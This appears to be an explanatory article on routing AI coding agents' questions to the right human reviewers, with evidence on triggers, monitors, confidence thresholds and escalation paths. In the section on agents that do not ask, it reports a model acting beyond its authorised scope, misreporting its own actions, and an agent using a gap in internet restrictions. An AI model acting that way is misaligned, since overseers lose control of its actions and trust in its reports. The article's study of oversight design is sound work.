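# Routing AI agents' questions to the right human reviewer: infrastructure, product and architectural decisions

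## What AI agents ask people, and who receives the question

An AI agent is a system that plans, acts through software tools and observes the results in a loop, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to write software and to run operational tasks, such as releasing a new version of a program or restarting a failed job. Eventually an agent reaches a decision it can't make alone, either because it lacks information or because the organisation reserves that decision for a person. Routing means identifying who should answer and getting the question to them while the work waits.

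Routing an agent's questions is hardly a problem in a team of two. It becomes one in a company where one person pays for the servers, another sets the terms of the free plan, and a third looks after the structure of the code, because not everyone who could reply to a question could answer it well.

### Why the instructions run out

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a repeating loop of planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools, and observing the outcome. For a coding agent, acting mostly means reading files, editing them and running commands, and observing means reading the commands' output, including any failed tests. In about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each prompt from a person led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred, according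 to *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026). People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, and the agent made the rest. These figures are rough because a model read the transcripts and judged who made each decision. Someone in the organisation would probably have wanted a say in a few of the agent's decisions.

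People rarely think of everything when they write an instruction. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) collected 163 real requests for changes to 31 software projects. The average request was about 300 words long but left out 4.5 requirements that a correct change depended on. The most common omissions concerned what the software should do. Others concerned its interfaces with other programs, its technical environment and the business meaning of a term. One requester reported that a program stripped spaces when it imported tab-separated files, but did not mention that imports of comma-separated files had to stay exactly as they were. The agents tested worked alone from the written requests and resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. Failure to recover the unstated requirements was the largest single cause of their problems.

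An agent can fill some gaps by reading the code, but it needs a person for decisions that nobody wrote down or that nobody has made yet. Lopopolo (2026) argues in *Harness engineering* that, for an agent, knowledge in chat threads or people's heads might as well not exist.

Suppose a product manager tells an agent to "let customers export their data". The agent can find the data and write and test the code that exports it to a file, but the instruction leaves three questions open. The first is whether the agent may create a queue and file storage in production, the live system that customers use. The obvious design uses both because a large export takes minutes. Each export waits in the queue until another program processes it, and the finished file stays in storage until the customer downloads it. The second question is whether customers on free accounts get the feature. The third is whether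 the export code should become a new service, a separate program that is deployed on its own, or part of an existing one.

| Kind of decision | What it covers | In the export task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure | Servers, data stores, credentials (the keys and passwords that give a program access), deployment, cost | May the agent create a production queue and storage? |
| Product | What users get, and on what terms | Do free accounts get exports? |
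| Architecture | How the parts of a system are divided and depend on each other | New service, or part of an existing one? |

These categories of decision overlap. Giving exports to free accounts may multiply the number of files and raise the storage bill, so the answer to the product question can change what the agent has to ask about infrastructure. Adding a new service also raises an infrastructure question, because the service needs somewhere to run.

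### Answers, permissions and reviews

Agents also ask people for three different things. A question, in the strict sense, is a request for information or a choice the agent lacks, such as whether free accounts get exports. In an approval request, the agent asks for permission to take an action it has already chosen, such as creating a particular storage area in production. Review of finished work comes later, usually when the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase that people examine before it becomes part of the product. The requester is the person who gave the agent its task. The reviewer is whoever answers the question, or approves, changes or rejects what the agent proposes, and may also be the requester.

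Approval, the most familiar form of human control, appears to account for only a minority of what agents ask people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to sort 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code by the reason the agent had stopped. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of turns, to ask for diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval or confirmation before an action in 11%. The requester may not be able to provide the missing credentials or access. These figures cover a single product and may undercount permission prompts, which can pause a turn without ending it. Still, a company that builds only an approval button will probably have no way to handle most of its agents' questions.

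### The default reviewer is the requester

The simplest route sends every question back to the person who assigned the task. According to their documentation, current coding agents do this unless someone configures or builds something else.

Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude says the agent asks for input when it needs permission to use a tool or has a clarifying question. Both kinds of request go to the user and pause the work. Clarifying questions are multiple choice, with two to four options, and the developer's application displays them to the user. Developers can connect the agent to an outside ticketing or approval system, but they must write the connection themselves. The agent can also start subordinate agents and give them parts of the job. These agents don't have the tool for asking questions, so any question that comes up in their work must go through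 the main agent or go unasked.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that approval requests from Codex, its coding agent, "route to you", the user, by default. In the usual configuration, the user sees a request when Codex needs to edit files outside its working directory or run a command that uses the network. A different setting sends eligible requests to a second agent, not to another person.

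The Copilot cloud agent, from the code-hosting company GitHub, applies the same default to finished work. It pushes its changes to a pull request and then, according to GitHub's user guide, adds the person who started the task as a reviewer, which notifies them. Questions during the work have become more common in GitHub's products too. In May, GitHub gave the Copilot agent in JetBrains code editors a tool for asking clarifying questions (GitHub, 2026).

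Asking the requester is a sensible default. The requester knows what they meant, probably cares about the result, and has a window open where the question can appear. Nobody has to maintain a directory of who decides what. For a developer working alone on a small program, the requester is the right person to answer all three export questions.

### Where the default fails

The product manager, for example, can say whether free accounts should get exports, but she may have no basis for saying whether the export code belongs in a new service. If the agent asks her anyway, she will see a short list of plausible options and can click on one. The agent then receives her guess in the same form as an architect's considered choice.

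The harm from a requester's lack of knowledge is hard to measure directly. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's session data, in which a model rated each user's expertise at the task in hand. Sessions with novices ended in verified success (a good outcome backed by evidence such as passing tests) 15% of the time, against 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. The data covers whole sessions rather than answers to individual questions, and the result is a correlation, though Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value. The study's treatment of expertise is more useful for routing than these success rates. It rates expertise by task rather than by person, and a requester can be the best available reviewer for one of the agent's questions and close to the worst for the next. For example, a senior engineer is a beginner on their first day with an unfamiliar programming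 language, while an accountant who has never programmed can be the expert on which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

Sometimes the requester knows the answer but has no authority to give it. The product manager might know what a storage area costs but not be authorized to spend the money. Some coding tools already enforce a similar limit on finished work. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns that where a codebase requires approvals before a change goes in, the requester's own approval of a Copilot pull request does not count toward the required number, so another person has to approve it. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that this keeps the review independent. Otherwise a developer could have an agent write a change and then approve it alone. But the rule covers only the finished change, not the answers the requester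 gave while the agent was working. By the time a second person looks, a week of work may depend on an answer the requester gave on the first morning.

An agent may also have a question when nobody is available to answer it. At OpenAI, where a team had agents write a whole product and found human attention to be the scarce resource, Lopopolo saw single runs last six hours or more, often while the people slept. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 paid jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, where clients may be unable to keep giving feedback through a long project. The agent could question a simulated client as much as it liked before it started to code, but not afterwards. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, delivered software that passed every check in 67 of the jobs. The 33 failures can't all be attributed to the lack of later answers, because an agent can ask the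 right questions and still write bad code. The original conversations between clients and human freelancers are better evidence of what early questions miss. Where requirements emerged after the first request, on average 69% of them did so in the first quarter of the conversation. Asking early therefore catches many of them, but close to a third emerged later, when an agent in the same position might have nobody to ask.

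Some agent tasks have no obvious requester. GitHub customers can set the Copilot agent to start automatically, either on a schedule or whenever somebody reports a problem. The person who set up that automation may have since moved to another team.

### The steps of a routed question

When the requester is the wrong person to ask, the question has to go to someone else. Escalation means passing a question or approval request from the agent to a person, or from one person to another with more knowledge or authority. It has no agreed standard, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the handover from agent to human as "an escalation pattern, not a settled protocol". The published designs still have enough in common to put the steps in order.

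1. Trigger. Something makes the agent stop. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, distinguish stopping points that people define in advance from those the agent requests for itself. For the second sort, *SPOQ* (2026), a design for teams of coding agents, lists ambiguity, blocked progress and decisions beyond the agent's scope. In the export task, a standing rule against creating anything in production would stop the agent at the queue. Probably no rule mentions free accounts, so there the agent itself has to detect that its instructions leave the matter open.

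2. Classification. A person or a program works out what kind of decision this is: infrastructure, product or architecture, and whether the agent needs an answer or a permission.

3. Choice of person. The kind of decision has to lead to a name. The ideal is a decision owner, the one named person or role with authority over a decision, who answers for its result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is strict on this point: if nobody can name an owner, escalation cannot end in an accountable verdict.

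4. Presentation. The reviewer sees the question along with enough context to answer it. Whoever decides about the production queue needs to see what the agent proposes to create and what it will cost, and may never have heard of the export feature.

5. Answer. The reviewer picks an option, supplies the missing fact, approves, amends or refuses, or passes the question on. Work that depended on the answer can then resume.

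6. Record. The system stores what the agent asked, who answered and what they decided, so that a later agent need not ask again and a later investigator can find out why free accounts have exports.

Designers have given these steps uneven attention. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an operation with three inputs: the state of the agent's work, the context of the decision, and the authority who receives it. Execution stops until that authority responds. This defines the pause clearly but treats the authority as already known, so the system must classify the question and choose a person before the operation begins. Luo and Leon-Garcia went further and built a prototype that pauses an agent, shows the proposed action to a reviewer, resumes according to the decision and logs the event. They ran it 50 times on each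 of three example applications. In every run, the "reviewer" was a script that approved everything. This is a fair test of the pause and the log, but it doesn't show whether the question would have reached anyone able to answer it.

Sending every question to the requester by default removes the need to classify questions or choose who should answer them. Both steps become necessary once the product manager's agent has to ask one person about the queue and another about the new service, and the coding agents do neither by default.

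## When an agent stops to ask

Something has to stop the agent before a question can be routed. A company can write a rule that pauses the agent before certain actions, rely on the agent to notice that it lacks something, or have a separate program watch the agent and step in.

### A fixed rule on the action

A rule compares an action the agent is about to take, such as a command, with a list somebody wrote in advance. The program then allows the action, refuses it, or makes the agent wait for a person. Under a rule against creating anything in production, the check happens whether or not the export agent recognises that the queue is sensitive.

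That holds only if the check is outside the agent. An agent may fail to follow an instruction to ask before it touches production. Luo and Leon-Garcia put their rules in a specification for the whole application, which lists its agents, its tools and the checkpoints where a person must respond. Two components outside the agents enforce this specification. One sits between the agents and the tools and data they use, and the other controls how the application's structure and permissions may change while it runs. This design is meant to keep the application within its limits without relying on any agent to follow instructions.

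A rule catches only what its author foresaw and could describe as an action. Rules work quite well for infrastructure decisions, because an agent can't create a queue without issuing a recognisable command. They work badly for product decisions, because an agent can give free accounts the export feature by editing one line in a file, and it may edit hundreds of lines that day. A rule on file edits would have to stop the agent at every edit to catch that one.

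By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, and many users switch this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions they did so over 40% of the time. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells the agent and has an interest in that conclusion, but the usage data does suggest that many users will turn off a rule that constantly stops the agent.

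### The agent's own judgement

An agent decides whether to ask using everything it has: the instruction, the code and the results of its work so far. It either asks a question or makes an assumption, which it may act on without telling anybody. The agent can fail by not asking a question it needed to ask or by asking one it didn't need to.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors. The study used 500 real reports of problems in 12 Python projects, all of which human annotators had judged complete enough to work from. GPT-4o condensed each report into a summary that left out the crucial details. Six other models then tried to fix the problems under three conditions: with the full report, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user they had to question. GPT-4o also played the simulated user, with access to the full report and instructions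 to answer only from it.

Asking questions helped all six models, raising the share of problems they solved by up to 74% over working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4, the best at using the answers, reached 89% of its success rate with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own.

For routing, it matters more whether agents ask when they aren't required to. In a second experiment, each agent received either a full report or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions, from neutral wording to telling the agent that its success depended on having all the relevant details. In the table, "missed" is the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent didn't ask, and "needless" is the share of complete tasks on which it did.

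| Model | Missed, neutral wording | Needless, neutral wording | Missed, strong wording | Needless, strong wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

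Stronger encouragement to ask made Claude Sonnet 4 better on both counts. It made Deepseek-v2 ask less, and it made Llama ask about nearly everything, whether or not anything was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was one of the better models at coding in the group. A company therefore can't assume that a sentence in the prompt will produce the right number of questions, or that a model that writes good code will ask when it needs to.

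These rates aren't a reliable guide to current agents. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and the study counted only questions from the first three turns of each run. The summaries were also vaguer than most real requests, which should have made the gaps easier to notice. GPT-6 Astra's SWE-Clar score is newer, but it doesn't separate failures caused by missed questions from those caused by bad code.

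Vijayvargiya and colleagues also looked at what the agents asked. When required to ask, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per task. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four and obtained almost the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Deepseek-v2 often asked about implementation details, which someone who only reported a bug is unlikely to know. A maintainer of the project might have answered those questions quickly, but the experiment had only one person to ask.

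In 500,000 sessions of everyday use, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Experienced users approved fewer individual actions than new users but interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, the agent probably should have asked first.

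The agent stops to ask more often on complex tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that product features may affect how often it stops. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so another company's agent may behave quite differently.

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how it intends its models to behave. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revised version says the model should seek clarification as needed, and check when it expects that a person might not endorse their own request on reflection. The revision also lets the user override the principle about controlling side effects. That is reasonable for someone working alone, but in a company, the user who overrides the principle may not be the person who has to deal with the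 side effects.

### A separate monitor

A monitor is a program, often another model, that checks an agent's plan, proposed action or finished result, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Unlike a fixed rule, a monitor can take context into account. For example, one that compared the export code with the product manager's request might detect that nobody had decided about free accounts.

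*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that escalates medical cases through three tiers of AI agents. One component chooses which specialist agents a case needs, such as a nurse or a cardiologist, and a router assigns them to tiers. Each agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and whether it recommends escalation. One agent's recommendation, or the joint view of a tier, is enough to propose sending the case to the next tier, which can accept it or return it with feedback. Under certain conditions, the system asks for a human clinician.

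The design shows two ways a monitor can fail. The upper tier may reject an escalation that was justified. The system also picks its specialists at the start and can't add any later, so if a case needs expertise that nobody foresaw, escalation only reaches the agents already there. A monitor also has some of the same difficulty as the agent, because it too has to recognise that something is missing. If both run on similar models, they may well overlook the same things.

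### The threshold rule

The simplest monitor compares a signal with a threshold. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out this rule and a way to measure what it achieves. When the agent finishes a task, the result comes with a signal *s*, which should be higher when the work is more likely to be right. In the paper's case study, the signal is the agent's stated confidence. The organisation picks a threshold τ (tau). The program accepts the result if *s* is at least τ and otherwise sends it to a person.

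Each threshold gives the following quantities:

- Autonomous coverage, c(τ), is the share of tasks that go through without a person.
- The human-review rate, e(τ) = 1 − c(τ), is the share that people have to look at.
- a(τ) is the success rate among the results that go through.
- h is the success rate among the tasks that people review.

The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is then

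R(τ) = c(τ) × a(τ) + e(τ) × h

Take ten invented tasks, ordered by the agent's confidence. The agent gets seven of them right.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Result | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

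Suppose reviewers get 90% of their cases right. With a threshold of 0.60, nine of the ten results skip review and seven of those are right. People review one task in ten, and reliability is 0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.79. With a threshold of 0.75, seven results skip review and six of those are right. People review three tasks in ten, and reliability rises to 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87.

More review can lower reliability. At a threshold of 0.90, people review half the tasks and reliability falls to 0.85, because the agent had already got the two extra tasks (6 and 7) right and reviewers sometimes make mistakes. The result depends heavily on h. To reach 85% reliability at a threshold of 0.75, an organisation needs reviewers who get at least 83% of their cases right, which becomes harder as cases pile up and people tire. Chatrath and colleagues calculate a similar break-even figure, with a margin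 for statistical error, that an organisation can check its reviewers against. They also choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another, since it may perform worse on new cases than on those used to choose it.

A threshold is useful only if the signal tends to score the agent's mistakes lower than its correct answers. If an agent reports 0.95 for every task, no threshold can separate the two. In the case study, an audit of patient records covering 16 agent systems and 750 cases, GPT-5.4 alone was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. GPT-5.4 therefore needed 96 more reviews per thousand audits, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence was the better guide to its errors. These figures depend on an assumption about how well the reviewers would do.

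The rule suits finished work better than questions asked mid-task. Chatrath and colleagues can test many thresholds on the same saved runs because the agent has already finished. An answer given mid-task changes what the agent does next, so comparing policies for such questions requires rerunning or simulating the work under each policy.

### Why confidence is not enough

In the example, the agent got task 3 wrong despite being 95% confident. To catch that error, the threshold would have to exceed 0.95, and people would then review eight out of ten tasks. That much review is probably worth it if the error deleted customers' files, but probably not if it put the wrong label on a button. The reliability formula counts either error as a single failure.

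If the agent's confidence is accurate, meaning it is right 95% of the time when it reports 0.95, the expected loss from letting a result through is the chance of error multiplied by the cost of the error. An action at 0.95 confidence that could do $50,000 of damage has an expected loss of $2,500, while one at 0.60 that could do $100 of damage has an expected loss of $40. A confidence threshold of 0.75 would send the action with the $40 expected loss to a person and let the one with the $2,500 expected loss through.

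Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional second condition that limits the losses an organisation will accept, for example by capping the probability of a particular severe event. The threshold then has to satisfy both conditions.

Kim and colleagues found that consequence mattered in their medical system as well. Requests for human review often came with high agent confidence, and most of those above 0.90 came from cases that the system rated as high or critical risk. The confidence score measures how sure an agent is of its risk assessment, so an agent can be very confident that a case is dangerous. A rule that called a clinician only when confidence was low would have missed these cases.

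The damage from a mistake also depends on whether anyone can undo the action and on its blast radius, meaning how much of a system and how many users it would affect. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A rule that always paused before those would stop an agent about once in 125 actions on average, which is far easier to tolerate than approving every action. The estimate is rough because a model classified the actions and saw each one in isolation. Someone also has to decide which actions require a pause, and reviewers don't always agree about which ones are risky.

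Authority is a separate matter for agents, as it is for requesters. An agent might correctly predict that the company will want free accounts to have exports, but still not be entitled to decide it. A sensible trigger therefore stops the agent, however confident it is, when the decision belongs to somebody else or a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. It uses the confidence threshold for all other decisions.

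### Agents that do not ask

An agent produces no question to route if it doesn't recognise the limits of its authority, or recognises them and carries on. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, partly for this reason. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had trouble with "scope authorization", meaning that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. These are press accounts of internal tests, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it occurs.

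Agents may fail to ask partly because of the persistence that makes them useful. In an interview reported in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and having it keep working when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "laziness" but got worse at staying in scope. If that trade-off is general, agents won't necessarily ask more reliably as they become more capable.

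The model also sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. A monitor that relies on the agent's own reports could miss an action that should have triggered a review, so it needs an independent record of the commands the agent ran.

OpenAI appears to have reached a similar conclusion about relying on the model alone. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), published the day after the news broke, describes a line of always-on agents that combine rules for taking action, further rules set by the user, and a separate check before the agent acts. Controls outside the model can also have gaps. Mint also reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. And a control on actions would still have let the export agent edit the line that gave free accounts the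 feature.

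## Why infrastructure, product and architectural questions need different reviewers

The company could send all three of the export agent's questions, about the production queue, free accounts and the new service, to one trusted senior engineer. That would be much simpler than keeping three routes, so separate routes are worth the trouble only if different reviewers give better answers, or answers that nobody will soon overturn.

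### Four reasons to match the reviewer to the decision

The right reviewer for a question knows the relevant facts, can spot a wrong answer that looks right, has the authority to commit the organisation to a decision, and will have to deal with the consequences. One person may meet some of these criteria but not others.

The first reason is that different reviewers know different facts. The engineer who runs the production systems knows that the company already has a storage area with suitable access rules. The product manager knows that the sales team has been offering exports as a reason to upgrade from the free plan. Neither fact is in the code, and neither person is likely to know what the other knows. A patient generalist could learn both by asking around, so in this respect choosing the right reviewer mostly saves time.

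Extra effort helps a reviewer less when an answer is plausible but wrong, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Suppose the agent sensibly proposes offering exports only to paying customers because storing the files costs money. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people, in many cases, a right to receive the personal data they have given a company in a machine-readable form, whether or not they pay. The company could meet such requests without offering the feature to free accounts, but somebody has to know that the right exists, and a lawyer would probably think of it at once when a senior engineer might not.

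Research on code review gives this reason some support. Porter and colleagues found that reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they caught, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) summarises work by Thongtanunam and colleagues, who found more defect-prone modules where the reviewers had little experience of either writing or reviewing the code. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) adds that specialist knowledge helps reviewers find complex faults such as race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Only about 1% of review comments address security, which suggests that ordinary reviewers seldom look for security problems. These studies concern finished code, report mostly correlations, and did not compare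 a product manager with an engineer on a product question, such as one about the free plan.

Neither better documentation nor a better model can supply the authority to make a decision. If a senior engineer approves free exports, the product manager can still reverse that decision after the agent has built on it, even if the engineer is right about what customers want.

Finally, reviewers have different incentives. An engineer who will be woken at night if the queue jams has more reason to ask what happens when it fills up than a requester who wants the feature by Friday. Studies of code ownership fit this idea, since parts of a codebase with stronger ownership tend to have fewer defects, but owners also know their code better, so the studies can't separate the effect of incentives from that of knowledge. An infrastructure engineer who is blamed for outages but gets no credit for features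 may also reject useful changes to keep the systems stable. Incentives are therefore a better reason to consult the people who will live with a decision than to let them make the final decision.

Applied to the three questions, the four reasons point to these people:

| | Production queue and storage | Exports for free accounts | New service or existing one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the facts | Engineer who runs the systems | Product manager | Owners of the components involved |
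| Can detect a plausible wrong answer | Engineer who runs the systems | Product manager, with a lawyer on personal data | Engineer who has maintained similar services |
| Can commit the organisation | Service owner, or the budget holder above a spending limit | Product manager, or head of product if the plan's terms change | Lead engineer of the team that will own the code |
| Lives with the result | On-call engineer | Product manager and customer support | Team that maintains the export code |

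The product manager appears in every row of the free-account column and is also the requester, so the default route already works for that question. Routing by domain changes the reviewer for the other two, but in the queue column, the engineer who knows most about the storage may not be allowed to pay for it.

### Three escalation paths

An escalation path is the ordered list of people or roles a question goes to, and how long each has to answer. Finding out who fills a role on a given day is a separate problem. The times in this table are examples, and a bank will probably choose different ones from a start-up.

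| | Infrastructure | Product | Architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers first | Service owner, or the on-call engineer if production is failing | Product manager for the feature | Owners of the affected components, who give written advice |
| Answers next | Second on-call engineer, then the infrastructure manager | Designer or lawyer where needed, then head of product | Lead engineer, who decides, then head of engineering if owners object |
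| Time for each step | 15 minutes if production is failing, otherwise half a day | One or two working days | Three to five working days |
| Evidence needed | Exact change, cost, what depends on it, how to undo it | Users affected, what they have now, what each option would give them | Alternatives, the dependencies each creates, earlier decisions, cost of reversing |

#### Infrastructure

Infrastructure questions need short deadlines because a system may be failing, or a job may be half finished, while the agent waits. Sorting these questions depends on how much the action could affect and whether anyone can undo it. Creating an empty queue affects nothing that already exists and takes one command to reverse, so the service owner (the person or team responsible for running that service) can approve it between other tasks. Changing the access rules on a database that ten services share is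 also easy to reverse, but all ten may fail before anyone does so, so somebody should be watching the systems when the change takes effect. Deleting a storage area full of customers' files may be impossible to reverse, so it should wait for the service owner, even until Monday.

A program can do the initial sorting. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, a guide to its task-tracking software, gives the example of a rule that goes through open security tasks each morning. Low-risk fixes that are easy to undo go to a coding agent, which opens a pull request. Severe problems, and any that touch critical infrastructure, go to "the right engineer" with a summary before anyone changes anything. Atlassian sells Jira, and the guide gives no deadlines or figures on results.

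The on-call engineer is whoever's turn it is to respond to operational problems at a given hour. They should get an agent's question only if production is failing or waiting would do damage. They can judge whether restarting the queue is safe tonight, but they may never have worked on exports, so they are poorly placed to judge whether the company should keep a second queue for years. A sensible compromise is to let them approve the temporary repair and leave the permanent change to the service owner in the morning. Silence never counts as approval, so if they don't answer within 15 minutes, the question moves to the second on-call engineer.

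Companies sometimes announce a rule for infrastructure review without specifying who should do the review. After a December 2025 incident affecting Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, Amazon said it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". It blamed the incident on an engineer's access role, which had broader permissions than expected, and denied that the autonomy of its AI tool was the problem. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer. A colleague at the next desk and the owner of the affected service would both seem to qualify, but the colleague, unlike the owner, might not know what depends on the service.

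#### Product

Product questions go first to the product manager for the feature. A designer joins if the answer changes what users see, and a lawyer joins if it touches personal data, contracts or public promises. A change to what a whole plan includes goes to the head of product, because it affects prices and what the sales team can offer.

Product questions can usually wait a day or two. The agent can build exports for every account and leave them switched off for free ones, so the company only has to decide before release whether free accounts get them. A mistake that has already reached customers can't wait. If an export contains another customer's records, the on-call engineer should switch the feature off immediately, and the product manager and lawyer can then decide what to tell people.

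The evidence should describe customers rather than code. "Should the entitlement check default to true for tier 0?" might be the free-account question worded in terms of the code, and a product manager could easily give the opposite answer to the one she intends. She needs to know how many accounts the decision affects, what those customers can do today, and what each option would give them.

Reversing a product decision can be easy in the code and still disrupt customers. An engineer can withdraw free exports by changing one line, but by then thousands of people may rely on them every month. An agent that sorts questions only by how easily it can restore the old code will therefore treat some important product decisions as trivial.

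#### Architecture

Suppose the agent builds the export feature as a new service that reads customer records directly from the main database. The service passes its tests and works on the first day, and nobody foresees the extra work it will cause. Six months later, another team wants to change how the database stores those records, and has to change two services and release them in the right order. Other programs have also started calling the export service, so merging it back into the main application would take weeks.

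Agents can already make structural decisions in the course of a short conversation. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a 90-minute discussion among 22 people at a software conference in July. One participant had asked Claude whether a component should become its own service, and said that after a few exchanges "the damn thing went and split the whole thing into a separate service". The participant was pleased with the result.

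A requester may also determine a system's structure without knowing it. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) cites earlier research in which changing only a prompt's wording led agents to build structurally different systems for the same task. Its own experiments compared two architectures under four sets of instructions and found that the size of the instructions' effect depended on the architecture. An AI reviewer that reasoned about how well the code held together changed the structure of a system that the instructions hadn't changed. Adding a second model to review the first may therefore add another architectural decision that somebody still has to judge.

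The evidence that agents make worse structural decisions than people do is less clear. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) collects evidence on both sides. Over long series of changes, agents' code lost its structure faster than people's. When researchers added structural requirements to a task, such as layers that the code had to respect, the share of tests that agents passed fell by 27 percentage points on average. But Larsen and Moghaddam found no change in the number of architectural smells (recognisable signs of poor structure) after Java projects adopted agents. Perhaps people on those projects were still reviewing the structure, or counting smells misses the slower kinds of damage. Either way, passing tests is weak evidence that a change respects the intended design, so a reviewer can't rely on test results to answer the new-service question.

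This path therefore starts with the owners of the components that the decision would affect. In the export task, they are the teams responsible for the main application and the customer database. They reply in writing so that each team can read the other's objections without a meeting. The lead engineer of the team that will maintain the exports then decides. The owners advise but don't approve, so the lead engineer can go ahead if one team hasn't replied after five days, but should note that its advice is missing. A serious objection goes to the head of engineering.

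The lead engineer puts the result in an architecture decision record, a short document that states a structural choice, its reasons and its consequences. For the exports it might read:

> Exports run inside the existing reporting service. Exports and reports read the same customer records, and one team maintains both. A very large export may slow down reports. This decision should be reconsidered if exports exceed 5,000 a day.

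Van Heesch and colleagues trace this lightweight form to Michael Nygard, whose records are short text files that engineers keep under version control. The form is popular because it takes little effort, though it handles complicated decisions less well than fuller templates. Participants had also found a newer use for the records, which is to tell agents what the team decided, since agents don't retain what happened in earlier sessions. The next agent that works on exports can read why there is no separate service instead of creating one.

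The group broadly agreed that people should keep making architectural decisions and remain accountable for them. That isn't very surprising, because the participants were interested in software design and had met to discuss whether it still needs people. Twelve of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire were academics. Their rule for deciding how much oversight a choice needs is more useful. It combines how uncertain the choice is with how hard it would be to change later. Where to put the export code scores fairly high on both. The name of a function inside it scores low on both, so the agent can choose that alone.

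*A-SAW* (2026) proposes a stricter version of the path, in which agents may draft architecture documents but can't add them to the main version. Human reviewers check each draft's facts, assess its reasoning, supply outside references that the agent couldn't reach, and sign an approval table. That seems reasonable for a decision that binds several teams, but it would probably be too much for an export feature in a company of 30 people.

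*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can take over the inspection of pull requests. It recommends protecting a system's structure through design documents, decision records and dedicated architecture reviews instead, because people who review individual changes mostly comment on surface defects and style. If that's right, an agent should ask whether a new service is needed before writing it. A reviewer who first sees the service in a pull request will probably comment on details such as its error messages, not on whether it is needed.

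### Questions that belong to more than one domain

Suppose the agent asks where to keep finished export files. The answer also determines how long customers can download a file, how long the company holds personal data, and how much it pays every month, so the question involves more than infrastructure.

The next table shows how closely these are linked. Its figures are invented. Paying customers make 20,000 half-gigabyte exports a month, opening the feature to free accounts raises the total to 200,000, and storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month. The amount stored is the monthly volume multiplied by the number of months the company keeps each file.

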